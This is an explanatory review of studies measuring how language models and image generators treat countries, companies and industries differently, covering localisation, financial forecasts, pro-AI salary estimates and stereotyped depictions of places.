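Even a profile with the location "Unknown" raised the rate, to 0.5% with the profile alone and 2.9% with both methods. Some answers treated the word as a place, as in "the kingdom of Unknown". The count relied mainly on exact text matches, so ordinary uses of the word "unknown" may account for some of the increase. In every model, users in Oceania had the highest rate of such mentions relative to the global average.

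A model can mention a user's country without stereotyping the user. Gemini 3 Flash set an Australian user's action film in Sydney, which is harmless and may even be welcome. But when a user in Kiribati, a country of low-lying Pacific islands, asked for a metaphor about time, Qwen3-8B wrote that time is "a tide in Kiribati". This is stereotyping because the model used the country's best-known feature in place of any knowledge of the person.

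### Recognising a country without using its units

Localisation is useful when the best answer depends on the user's country. A French user who asks what temperature a thermometer shows should get 40 °C, while an American should get 104 °F. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested whether models do this. They wrote conversations with users from ten countries and included clues to the user's country, such as a national shop or a local phone-number format. Each ended with a question about a picture, which the model had to answer with a number and a unit of temperature, distance, speed, size or money.

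The best model from each of four families named the user's country correctly about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two. These models chose the right unit much less often. The two results are not directly comparable, because models with no information about the user still chose the right unit in roughly 30% to 60% of cases. Even so, the gap shows that models often recognise a user's country and still choose the wrong unit.

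Telling larger models to work out the user's background before answering mostly closed the gap. When there was no clue to the user's background, models that guessed a country most often named the United States, yet they mostly answered in metric units.

Col and Chan found that models use a person's location too much, and Miao and colleagues found that they use it too little. The tasks explain much of the difference, because a model is more likely to use an explicit label at the top of a prompt than a shop name mentioned three messages earlier. The same model could have both faults. For example, it could give an Indian user prices in dollars and also fill the stories it writes for them with elephants.

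### Worse answers and refusals

It is less clear whether models give worse answers or refuse more often because of the country a user says they come from. The Oversight Board's study of refusals and Afolabi and colleagues' test of factual accuracy varied the country a request was about, not the user's stated country.

The names in a question can affect whether a model refuses to answer it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) gave 29 models logic puzzles about people with names from seven nationality groups. The nationality of the names was irrelevant to the logic, but a small DeepSeek model, R1 7B, refused 46% of the puzzles with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. When it did answer, its accuracy varied by only about six points. For 23 of the 29 models, accuracy on puzzles with each nationality's names was within 4.7 points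 of accuracy on puzzles with letters instead of names. The large difference in R1 7B's refusals is therefore an exception, and it concerns the people in the puzzles, not the user.

A direct test would send a model the same medical, legal and technical questions, changing only the user's stated country. The questions would need answers that are the same everywhere. Judges who did not know the stated country would then check accuracy, detail and refusals separately.

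### From test prompts to deployed systems

Employers are more likely to have a model score hundreds of different CVs and then interview the top scorers than to choose between two people who differ only in birthplace. A half-point difference would not affect most applicants, but it could decide who gets the last interview when many scores are nearly equal. The size of the harm depends on the cut-off and on how closely the scores cluster, which researchers cannot learn from the model alone.

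More realistic tests can also reveal bias that simple ones miss. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic hiring context produced differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple tests can also overstate bias if, in practice, a recruiter checks the model's recommendations and corrects them.

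In some deployed systems, the model does not make decisions. The UK Home Office has tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews for caseworkers. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that 9% of the summaries were so flawed that officials removed them from the pilot. If such errors were more common in interviews conducted through certain interpreters, applicants of some nationalities would be worse off even if the model had no preference between countries. A paired test that changes one word in an application would not detect this disparity.

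Tests of chatbots have a similar limit, because companies decide whether to supply a location, how to word it and what else the system prompt contains. Col and Chan also chose requests for which location was irrelevant, so their rates don't measure how often location makes an answer worse in everyday use, when many people ask about local shops, laws or weather.

Researchers can test hiring without access to an employer's software by sending matched fictitious applications to real vacancies. Keita and colleagues describe one such experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Varying nationality instead, and comparing employers that use a model with those that don't, would measure the combined effect of the model, its instructions and the people who act on its scores.

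## How models favour some industries and companies

People ask chatbots what to invest in, what to study and how much a job should pay, and financial firms use models to read company reports. Researchers look for sector bias with paired tests, which keep the evidence fixed and change only the industry, company or job title.

It is hard to test for bias by changing only the industry in a prompt, because the same facts can justify different judgements in different industries. A level of debt that is normal for an electricity company can be alarming for a software company. Researchers therefore use evidence that means the same in every industry, such as an argument that a share price will rise by 5%, or text that makes the right answer clear whichever company it names.

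The simplest test for company bias is to compare a model's output with and without the company's name in the prompt. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) did this for texts about Japanese companies and found that the name affected the models' sentiment scores. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites a similar finding from 2023. This effect is a fault when the task is to classify the tone of a text, but an analyst deciding whether to invest should use what they know about the company, so bias in investment decisions has to be tested more carefully.

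### Balanced arguments about 427 companies

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested six models on 427 companies that had stayed in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for five years. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, invent arguments for buying and selling each company's shares. Every buy argument predicted a 5% rise in the price and every sell argument a 5% fall. The six models received equal numbers of both and had to answer "buy" or "sell". The researchers asked about each company ten times and shuffled the arguments each time. They then calculated

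preference score = |buy answers − sell answers| / 10

The score measures how strongly a model leans, but not in which direction. A model scores 0.8 whether it answers "buy" nine times and "sell" once or the reverse. A model that answered at random would score about 0.25 on average, because ten random answers usually don't split evenly.

The table shows the sectors in which each model leaned most and least, and its average scores for the largest and smallest quarters of the companies by market value.

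| Model | Strongest lean | Weakest lean | p-value of the gap | Largest companies | Smallest companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Energy, 0.96 | Consumer defensive, 0.75 | <0.001 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Technology, 0.84 | Basic materials, 0.63 | 0.014 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 235B | Utilities, 0.65 | Consumer cyclical, 0.41 | 0.003 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Energy, 0.54 | Basic materials, 0.33 | 0.035 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
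| GPT-4.1 | Energy, 0.48 | Communication services, 0.34 | 0.091 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 24B | Basic materials, 0.47 | Communication services, 0.32 | 0.124 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The gap between sectors was statistically significant in four of the six models. But the researchers chose the highest and lowest of 11 sectors after seeing the scores, and two sectors chosen that way will often differ by chance. After a strict correction for the 55 possible pairs, only Llama 4 Scout's gap could remain significant. The top-ranked sector also varied between models, so the results are weak evidence that the models favour the same industry.

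The result for company size is more consistent. All six models leaned more strongly toward either buying or selling shares in the largest companies than in the smallest, and four showed significant differences by size. Lee and colleagues describe this as a preference for large companies, but the published scores show only that the models are more decided about them, since a model that always sold their shares would score the same as one that always bought them. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) describes a study with a compatible result, in which the confidence of Qwen models varied with a company's size and sector. Even the smallest companies in Lee and colleagues' test belong to the S&P 500, so the test doesn't cover small businesses.

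### Adding evidence against the preference

A preference that matters only when the invented arguments are evenly balanced is easy to defend, because an investor who knows the company would also fall back on that knowledge. Lee and colleagues therefore tested each model in the sector where its preference was strongest, giving it more arguments against its usual answer than for it.

The models almost always changed their usual answer when every argument opposed it, but did so much less often when some arguments still supported it. With two arguments for buying and three for selling, for example, the predicted price changes add up to a 5% fall, but models that had favoured buying often still chose to buy. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which had the strongest leanings, were particularly unlikely to change their answers, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed theirs more often.

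The researchers also strengthened the opposing arguments in a test of investment styles. All six models favoured contrarian arguments (that shares which have fallen will recover) over momentum arguments (that a trend will continue). Even when the predicted move was 15% in the opposing arguments and only 5% in the supporting ones, most models changed their answer less than 60% of the time.

Lee and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Some of this resistance to new evidence may be reasonable, since a model trained on a lot of information about a company could give little weight to invented news on either side. The researchers also warn that the test doesn't suit reasoning models, which could add up the percentages. Models built for finance are not necessarily safer. Zhou, Ni and colleagues compared 23 models in *Are LLMs Rational Investors?* and found more pronounced financial biases in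 the specialised ones.

### Advice and salary estimates that favour AI

Models favour AI more consistently than any other sector. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked for the five best investments, fields of study, careers and start-up ideas, without mentioning AI. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and when it appeared it usually came first, with an average position of 1.2. It was in nearly every list of fields of study and start-up ideas, 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists.

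The researchers call this result prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such lists. The questions also asked what was best at the moment, and they cite other work in which such wording made models recommend AI more often.

For a firmer baseline, the researchers used US Labor Department records of jobs for which employers had applied to hire foreign workers. They formed 495 pairs, each matching an AI job with a non-AI job by occupation, industry, state, year and wage level. The models estimated the salary for each job under its own title and under the other job's title, with all other details unchanged. For example, a software developer's job might be relabelled as a machine learning engineer's.

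An AI job title raised the predicted salary by 10.2% on average (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 11.4). In the records, wage figures for the AI jobs were only 2.7% higher than for the matched jobs. The models therefore overestimated salaries for AI jobs by about 7% relative to the matched jobs (1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.073).

The 10.2% is good evidence that the title affects the estimate, but the 7% is less certain. The records list the "prevailing wage", an official figure for typical pay in an occupation and area at a given skill level. Two jobs with the same occupation code and wage level will have similar prevailing wages even if employers pay the AI specialist much more. So the models may be partly right about a pay premium that prevailing wages don't capture.

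The third experiment tested whether the models simply favour technology. Trabelsi and colleagues asked them how many degrees and certificates American AI programmes awarded each year, and compared the errors with those for matched programmes in other computing fields, such as cybersecurity. They measured each error as

error = log((1 + predicted awards) / (1 + actual awards))

Adding 1 keeps the formula usable for programmes with no awards, which accounted for about a third of the yearly records. The ratio inside the logarithm was 28% higher for AI programmes than for the others, and all 11 models erred in this direction. A general bias in favour of computing can't explain this. But the difference was only 15% among programmes whose record from the previous year was in the prompt. Much of the exaggeration therefore seems to occur where the models had little information about a programme besides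 its name.

### Energy and real estate in company filings

Real documents are a more realistic test than invented arguments, but they make bias harder to identify. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 3,575 annual and quarterly reports that S&P 500 companies filed between 2013 and 2024. The models scored the outlook from −1 (bad) to +1 (good). These scores were supposed to be neutral, and the researchers tested whether assigning a model an investor's role changed them. They also compared 11 sectors using the scores from one model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

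The model rated energy companies' reports most negatively and real estate companies' reports most positively. Its lowest average score, −0.36, was for energy reports in the role of a risk manager, and its highest, +0.33, was for real estate reports in the role of a buy-and-hold investor. Much of that range comes from the roles, since the risk manager's average across all sectors was −0.30, only slightly above its score for energy.

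The sector gap alone does not show bias, because an unbiased analyst reading the same company reports could have ranked the two sectors in the same order. Oil prices collapsed in 2014 and again in 2020, and energy companies had to report the losses. Rental income is usually steadier.

The scores also contain some real information about companies. Averaged across models and roles, the companies with the highest-scoring fifth of reports outperformed those with the lowest-scoring fifth by about 3 percentage points over the following year. Splitting that comparison by sector could reveal bias. For example, if energy companies regularly did better than their scores implied, those scores were too low. Asaad and colleagues did not report this split. In one check they hid the companies' names, which hardly changed the effect of the roles, but they did not report how this affected the gap between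 sectors.

A description of the user's investment preferences changed DeepSeek's supposedly neutral score two to four times as much for companies worth less than $10 billion as for those worth more than $50 billion. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that models have firmer views on large companies.

### Swapping companies from different regions

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, avoided the problem of differing documents by putting different company names into the same sentences. They used 1,200 companies from ten industries, with a mix of regions and ownership types. Sixteen open-weight models judged sentiment, financial risk, regulatory violations and product quality in English, Chinese and Russian. Each of these four tasks had about 1,000 sentences, written so that the right answer was clear whichever company appeared.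 For instance, a recall of dangerous products would reflect badly on any manufacturer's product quality.

The researchers gave favourable labels positive values and unfavourable ones negative values, then weighted them by the probability the model assigned to each label. For each sentence,

company score = (value with this company − average value for all companies) / standard deviation across companies

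The scores here are averages over sentences and tasks. Western companies scored 0.045 on average and companies from the Global South scored −0.023. Retailers scored 0.054, while pharmaceutical, real estate and defence companies together averaged −0.044. Individual companies differed far more. Google scored 0.82 and Microsoft 0.69, compared with −0.59 for PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, and −0.54 for Zimbabwe Defence Industries.

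Real estate was among the lowest-scoring industries in this study and the highest in the filings study. An industry's position can also change between tasks within the same study. Financial companies scored 0.10 for product quality and −0.14 for regulatory violations, while agricultural companies scored −0.08 and 0.10 on the same two tasks.

The scores also don't show how often a company's name changed the model's answer. Suppose a sentence describes an obvious violation, and a model gives the label "violation" a probability of 95% with one company's name and 97% with another's. If "violation" counts as −1 and the other label as +1, the scores are −0.90 and −0.94. If the standard deviation across companies is 0.02, the two companies are two standard deviations apart even though the model gives both the same label. The gap of 0.07 between Western and Global South companies could likewise have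 little effect on decisions.

Region, industry and ownership are also hard to separate in the extreme cases. Three of the lowest-scoring companies (PDVSA, Zimbabwe Defence Industries and Zimbabwe's national railway) are state-owned and in the Global South. The main results don't include a comparison of state-owned and private companies.

The names of companies, countries and politicians shifted the models' answers more than twice as much in English as in Chinese or Russian. Using a country's own language didn't raise the scores of its companies and politicians. Chinese entities scored lower in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese prompts make models more favourable to the Chinese government.

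### Forecasts for Chinese companies

Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, compared ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) with DeepSeek R1 on 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. They gave each model a company's name and stock code and asked it to predict the company's share price and earnings per share on 31 December 2024. Both models' training data ended in mid-2024, before these figures were known. A possible explanation for the difference between the models' predictions is that China's financial press is more critical of companies than foreign coverage is.

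ChatGPT was more optimistic than DeepSeek. Judging by the published averages, ChatGPT predicted a share price of about 22.0 yuan and DeepSeek one of 19.6, while the actual average was 19.3. Both models overestimated earnings per share, but ChatGPT did so by much more. The averages imply predictions of 1.17 yuan for ChatGPT and 0.77 for DeepSeek, against an actual 0.59. ChatGPT's average error was 12% larger than DeepSeek's for prices and 68% larger for earnings.

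The researchers suspected that ChatGPT had missed bad news. Between June 2022 and June 2024, the average company appeared in about 27 articles in Chinese financial media but only 1.7 in American sources, and the Chinese coverage was more negative. For each company, they calculated

negative-news gap = (Chinese negative articles − US negative articles) / (Chinese negative articles + US negative articles)

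A company with nine negative articles in Chinese media and one in American media has a gap of 0.8, close to the average of 0.78. The larger the gap, the more optimistic ChatGPT was compared with DeepSeek. The same measure for positive news had the opposite effect, so missing news can bias a forecast in either direction. The researchers' estimates imply that ChatGPT was slightly more pessimistic than DeepSeek when nearly all of a company's good news was in Chinese media.

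Cao and colleagues' most informative test added summaries of Chinese news articles to both models' prompts. DeepSeek's forecasts hardly changed, while ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by about 3.2 yuan relative to DeepSeek's. The remaining differences in price and earnings forecasts were small enough to be due to chance. Letting the models search the web reduced the gap between their price forecasts by 78%, and writing the prompts in Mandarin reduced it by about a third. The two models' forecasts did not differ significantly for 5,844 American companies or for 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names.

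This is strong evidence that missing information caused most of ChatGPT's extra optimism. Cao and colleagues also argue that the news was entirely absent from its training data, because a model that had learned it weakly would have changed its forecasts only partly. This argument is less convincing, since news in a prompt can easily outweigh something a model has learned weakly.

These results are consistent with the lower scores for companies from the Global South. Elbouanani and colleagues compared different companies within the same models, while Cao and colleagues compared two models' forecasts for the same companies. ChatGPT could rate Chinese companies lower than American ones and still rate them higher than DeepSeek does.

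Mentioning a country can also affect whether a model judges a financial claim to be true. In *Same Claim, Different Judgment*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had 22 models judge 144 claims as true or false, first without context and then in scenarios about investors in different regions. The models' scores fell more in scenarios about emerging Asian markets than in typical European and American ones. Only 23 of the claims were true, so changing a few verdicts could noticeably affect a model's score on them. The scenarios also described each market's regulation and attitudes to risk, so a model may have responded to those details rather than to the region itself.

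### Volume, tone and missing news

Researchers have suggested that news coverage could produce these leanings. Lee and colleagues argue that models form stronger views on large companies because they have read more about them. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that the media write less about companies that fail or disappear, so a model may learn mostly about companies that survived and underestimate the risk of failure. Lee and colleagues' experiment can't test this, because all 427 companies in it had stayed in the index for five years.

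Some companies score badly despite heavy coverage. TEPCO, which operated the Fukushima nuclear plant, is famous mainly for the 2011 disaster and had one of the lowest scores in Elbouanani and colleagues' audit. In such cases the tone of the coverage probably matters more than the volume. Trabelsi and colleagues similarly suggest that enthusiastic writing about AI has led models to associate AI with growth.

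They also suggest that post-training adds to the effect, because it rewards ambitious-sounding advice and because system prompts tell models that they are AI assistants. They tested neither idea, and all 11 of their models had been through post-training. Elbouanani and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models and found the same leanings in both, though weaker after tuning. This suggests that the bias between companies comes mainly from the original training text. The size of the reduction is uncertain, because they report identical figures for it and for a different measure.

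Missing local news has the best evidence of the three explanations, because Cao and colleagues supplied the missing news and found that the forecasts changed. Researchers could test the volume and tone of coverage similarly by training a model on articles about invented companies and varying how many articles each company has and how favourable they are.

### Effects on markets

If many investors follow models that favour large companies or the AI industry, more money will go to those companies and their share prices may rise. Journalists will then write about their success, and developers will train the next models on those articles. Kong and colleagues warn that this could strengthen companies that are already dominant. Trabelsi and colleagues raise a similar concern about students and job seekers, who may choose to study or work in AI because chatbots overstate its rewards.

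The effect on share prices could be limited, because investors without the bias can profit by selling overpriced shares. The 2024 study of Japanese companies includes a theoretical model in which trading between biased and unbiased investors sets the price. The researchers also compared the measured bias with companies' actual share performance, but this comparison can't show that investors acted on an AI model's advice.

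The closest thing to an observed effect is in professional analysts' earnings forecasts for Chinese companies, which Cao and colleagues compared before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Analysts at US-based firms became more optimistic than analysts at China-based firms, by an amount equal to 0.4% of the share price. The shift was larger for companies whose bad news appeared mainly in Chinese media, and it reversed for companies whose good news appeared mainly there. ChatGPT's own forecasts showed the same pattern.

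For American companies, the equivalent shift was 0.26% and not statistically significant. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance. Cao and colleagues had no data on which analysts used ChatGPT, and they describe the result as suggestive rather than proof that AI changed the forecasts.

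## How image generators depict countries

Image generators learn from captioned photographs that, like web text, come disproportionately from a few countries. They also add their own distortions, because they tend to repeat a few typical images of a place and leave out the rest.

### Where the training photographs come from

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used captions to estimate which countries appear in three public image collections: Re-LAION, DataComp1B and Conceptual Captions 12M. Developers have used such collections to train generators like Stable Diffusion. For each of 20 common subjects, including houses, cars, beaches and flags, the researchers sampled up to a million English captions per collection.

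Searching captions for place names works badly because "buffalo" can mean a city or an animal, and both England and Massachusetts have a Cambridge. The researchers instead had a language model pick out the place names, gave it the closest matches from a geographical database, and asked it which country the caption referred to. On 5,000 web captions they had labelled by hand, the method found 93% of the countries, and 91% of its answers were right. A second program removed pictures that didn't show the subject, such as a portrait of people whose caption mentions a house.

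The table shows the results for Re-LAION's English captions, next to approximate shares of the world's population.

| Region | Share of captions that name a place (%) | Share of world population (%) |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 8 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 9 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 59 |
| Africa, South America and Oceania | 9.7 | 24 |

North America has about 20 times as many of these pictures per person as Asia. Across the three collections, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48% of captions that name a place, compared with 3.8% for all of Africa and 1.8% for all of South America. In Re-LAION, the number of pictures of a country closely follows the size of its economy (a rank correlation of 0.84) but has little to do with its population (0.26). In Spanish captions, South America's share rises to 26.4%, and in Japanese captions, Japan comes first.

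More than half of the captions name no place, including 83% of Re-LAION's captions about kitchens. The method can't locate those pictures. They may have the most influence on which country a generator depicts by default, because a prompt that names no country resembles a caption that names none. People writing for readers in their own country have little reason to name it, so the American share could be even higher among these captions.

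### More pictures, but not always more variety

Basu and colleagues also tested whether countries with more pictures have more varied ones. They used the Vendi score, which estimates how many genuinely different pictures a set contains:

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between every pair of pictures, divided by the number of pictures. A set of 100 pictures scores 1 if they are all identical and 100 if they have nothing in common.

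Countries with more pictures tended to have more varied ones, but the rank correlation was only moderate, at 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp1B. Norway, for example, has more pictures than Mexico, but they are less varied because most show mountains, views and bridges. Part of the correlation may be due to sample size, since a larger set is more likely to include something unusual.

The generator narrows the range further. Real photographs were on average 2.7 times as varied as pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.3, an early model trained only on LAION images with English captions. Many generated pictures looked realistic, but together they covered almost none of the photographs' range. For example, the model tended to draw Indian cars as old and dilapidated, while the real pictures showed many kinds. Part of the gap comes from the prompts, which asked only for "a photo of" something in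 a country and often produced close-ups. Still, the result suggests that adding more pictures of India would not by itself make a generator's Indian cars more varied.

### The country a generator assumes

A generator can favour one country when the prompt names none, and it can distort a country that the prompt does name. Researchers need to test for these two faults separately, because a generator that sets weddings in California by default might still draw a convincing Nigerian wedding on request.

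Older models had strong Western defaults. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) reported hand-labelled results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022. All of its wedding pictures and 94% of its funeral pictures had Western settings. About 83% of its pictures for religious prompts, such as "a place of worship", showed Christian imagery. The study used only about 50 pictures per topic from each model, so the percentages are rough, but chance can't explain skews this large.

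Google's image search returned more varied pictures for the same prompts. For attractive places, such as a beautiful town, 99% of Stable Diffusion's pictures looked Western, compared with about 62% of the search results. Search results are an imperfect baseline because they vary with the searcher's language and location, but the difference suggests that the generator amplified a Western bias that already existed on the web.

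Newer models can have similar defaults. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, for a bride in a wedding dress with a groom at an outdoor ceremony. All four drew a white couple. The prompt did not call for one, because although "wedding dress" may suggest a Western ceremony, many brides in Seoul and Lagos wear white dresses too. This single example doesn't show how often this happens.

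Commercial systems also reveal a default in the prompts they rewrite before drawing. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) gave 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They sent each prompt in English with no country, then with a named place in a language spoken there, for 31 combinations of place and language. They turned each rewritten prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated

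distance from default = 1 − cosine similarity between the rewritten prompts with and without a place

American prompts were closest to the default in all three systems, with average distances of 0.21 to 0.31. British prompts came next, at 0.24 to 0.35, while Finnish prompts about Finland reached 0.47. Language may explain some of this, since the American and British prompts were in English, like the default ones. But German prompts about Germany were closer to the default than English prompts about Australia or India, so language can't explain the whole ranking.

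### GeoDiv: wealth and variety in 16 countries

Basu also led a study of what generators draw once the prompt names a country. In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion (2.1, 3 and 3.5) and FLUX.1-dev on ten kinds of object: backyards, bags, cars, chairs, cooking pots, dogs, houses, plates of food, shopfronts and stoves. The method has five steps:

1. Each model draws every object 250 times for each of 16 countries, from prompts such as "a photo of a car in Nigeria". This makes 160,000 pictures in total.
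2. Language models write questions about each object, such as what a house's walls are made of, and a list of possible answers. They also write a fixed set of questions about backgrounds, such as what type of road is visible.
3. A vision model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether a picture shows the feature in question. It then chooses one or more answers, or "none of the above".
4. The same model rates the picture's affluence from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxury), and the object's maintenance from 1 (severely damaged) to 5 (excellent).
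5. The researchers calculate how evenly the answers and ratings are spread.

For a question with n possible answers, where p is the share of pictures with each answer,

H = −Σ p ln p

diversity = (eᴴ − 1) / (n − 1)

eᴴ is the effective number of answers. Suppose a question about roads has four possible answers, and the pictures are split 80%, 10%, 10% and 0% among them. Then H is 0.64, eᴴ is 1.89 and the diversity score is 0.89 / 3, or about 0.30. The score would be 0 if every picture showed the same type of road and 1 if all four types were equally common.

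The Visual Diversity Index consists of the average scores for questions about the object and about the background. The Socio-Economic Visual Index covers affluence and maintenance, for which the researchers report both average ratings and diversity.

Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest, with an average rating of 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for maintenance. Those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom looked richest, with 3.53 for affluence and 4.30 for maintenance. In pictures of cars, 77% of those set in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of those set in the United States had a paved one. Dense buildings appeared behind the object in 57% of pictures of India and 17% of pictures of the Emirates.

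Countries that looked poorer did not consistently have less varied pictures. On the average of all four diversity scores, Colombia's pictures were among the most varied, while India's were among the least varied, along with those of Japan, Britain and the United States. Correcting a country's apparent poverty would therefore not necessarily make its pictures more varied.

Reducing the visible gap between rich and poor countries can conflict with producing varied images. FLUX.1 made almost everything look well kept, with an average maintenance rating of 4.73, so the gap was less visible. But its diversity score for maintenance was only 0.15, and the objects it drew were less varied than those of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the oldest model in the test.

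### What the GeoDiv scores can show

Some gap in apparent wealth between images of Japan and Nigeria is accurate, because Japan is richer. Some uniformity is accurate too. Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed 88% of British houses as brick, and most British houses are brick. The diversity score uses an even spread as its baseline, which is a strange target for affluence because a country's images would need to show as many luxury houses as impoverished ones to get a perfect score.

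Real photographs are a better baseline. Basu and colleagues ran the same analysis on GeoDE, a collection of pictures that people around the world took for researchers. The diversity score for the appearance of objects was 0.60 for GeoDE and 0.44 for the generated pictures. For backgrounds, the scores were 0.42 and 0.31. Maintenance showed the largest difference, with 0.61 for the photographs and an average of 0.34 for the generators. This is good evidence that the generators leave out real variety. To test whether they make Nigeria look poorer than it is, one would compare the average ratings of generated and real pictures from Nigeria.

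The vision model may itself be biased. For instance, it could rate a mud-brick house as poor even if local people would consider it comfortable. The researchers compared its ratings with those of people from the countries shown and found correlations of 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance. But they could not find enough raters in Nigeria or Turkey, so this check left out one of the three countries that came out poorest. A correlation also wouldn't reveal a constant error, such as rating every Nigerian picture half a point too low. Using a second vision model helps only if it doesn't share the first one's bias.

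Vision models can also fail to detect what a test is meant to measure. Dai and colleagues had two of them judge which side of a stereotype a picture showed. For nationality stereotypes, the models answered "neither" for 86% and 93% of pictures whose prompts didn't specify a side. A low rate of national stereotypes in such a test may therefore mean only that the model couldn't recognise them. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) addresses a related problem in reward models, which score generated pictures. It tests whether they recognise culturally specific details from ten countries, including Iran, South Africa and Chile.

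### What "USA" leaves out

A generator may know that two regions of a country look different and still ignore this when the prompt names only the country. Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2026), in *AI's Blind Spots*, had FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large draw 150 street views of every American state, every state capital and simply "USA". They used an image model to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then measured the distance between two sets of pictures as

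d = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ is the average of the lists in a set, and Σ describes how the lists vary around that average. The distance is small when two sets have similar averages and similar variation.

FLUX and Stable Diffusion both distinguished the states. For example, FLUX grouped Arizona, Nevada, New Mexico and Utah together, apart from the mountain states. When the prompt was only "USA", both models mostly drew dense city streets. In FLUX's pictures, New Jersey was closest to "USA", at a distance of 332, and Hawaii was furthest, at 2,595. For Stable Diffusion, the distances ranged from 414 for Illinois to 3,353 for Arizona.

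Beneduce and colleagues conclude that the general prompt reduces the country's variety to a metropolitan stereotype. The distances alone don't prove this, because even a perfectly mixed set of American pictures would probably look more like Illinois than Hawaii. Comparing the "USA" pictures with a mixture of all the state pictures would be a fairer test. Whether city streets are a biased choice also depends on the baseline, since about 80% of Americans live in areas the census counts as urban, though these include many small towns and suburbs.

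Some errors are confusion over names. FLUX generated European-looking buildings for Frankfort, Montpelier and Pierre, the capitals of Kentucky, Vermont and South Dakota. Stable Diffusion generated architecture like that of ancient Greece for Olympia, the capital of Washington state.

### Stereotypes added before drawing

When commercial systems rewrite prompts, they add stereotypes as well as a default country. Urman and colleagues looked for words that a system added often for one place and rarely for others. These words included "desert" and "palm" for Saudi Arabia, "pyramid" and "sphinx" for Egypt, and "sombrero" and "cactus" for Mexico.

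Switzerland and the Nordic countries, all rich, had the highest flattening scores, which measure how heavily a system relies on a few distinctive words and how widely it uses them. The ten most distinctive words for these places, such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", appeared in 77% to 96% of rewritten prompts, even though the topics included policing, politics and advertising. The study included at most one place in sub-Saharan Africa, so it can't show whether the region as a whole fares worse.

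To test whether rewriting prompts causes stereotypes in the pictures, the researchers gave the original and rewritten prompts to two open generators that don't rewrite prompts themselves. The prompts were in English and covered the United States, Britain, Australia and India. The rewritten prompts added kangaroos and the outback to pictures of Australia, cobblestones and pubs to those of Britain, and marigolds and the Taj Mahal to those of India. Because only the prompts changed, this is strong evidence that rewriting adds stereotypes. But the generators also drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts about India, so rewriting isn't the only source.

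### Values in the pictures of six current generators

A picture can have the right clothes and buildings for a country and still show relationships that are unusual there. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems for this, including GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6-Flash. It used 960 scenes that did not specify how people behaved, such as a family setting the rules for their home. The scenes covered six value dimensions from social psychologist Geert Hofstede's work, including individualism and "power distance", the acceptance of unequal authority.

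Three vision models looked for evidence of each side of a dimension in every picture and decided by majority vote. The score was

S = (A only − B only) / (A only + B only + both)

If 20 pictures supported only hierarchy, 60 only equality and 10 both, the score for power distance would be (20 − 60) / 90, or −0.44. In a check of 60 pictures, the vote agreed with human reviewers on 84% of judgements.

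All six image generators leaned towards equality, individual autonomy, care over achievement, long-term thinking and enjoyment. In the family scene, they all drew parents and children writing the rules together. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese changed average scores by at most 0.09. Setting the scene in China instead of the United States had a larger effect, raising power distance by 0.31 and lowering individualism by 0.22 in English prompts. Most systems still leaned the same way on every dimension, even though China scores 80 out of 100 for power distance on Hofstede's scale, compared with 40 for the United States.

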